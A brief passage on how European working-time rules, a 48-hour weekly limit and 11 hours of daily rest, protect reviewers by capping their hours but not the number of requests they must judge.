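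Ordinary employment law currently gives tired reviewers in Europe more protection. The rules that shortened European doctors' shifts, a 48-hour limit on the working week and 11 hours of daily rest, also cover most other employees. They limit how long a reviewer works, but not how many requests she has to judge in that time.
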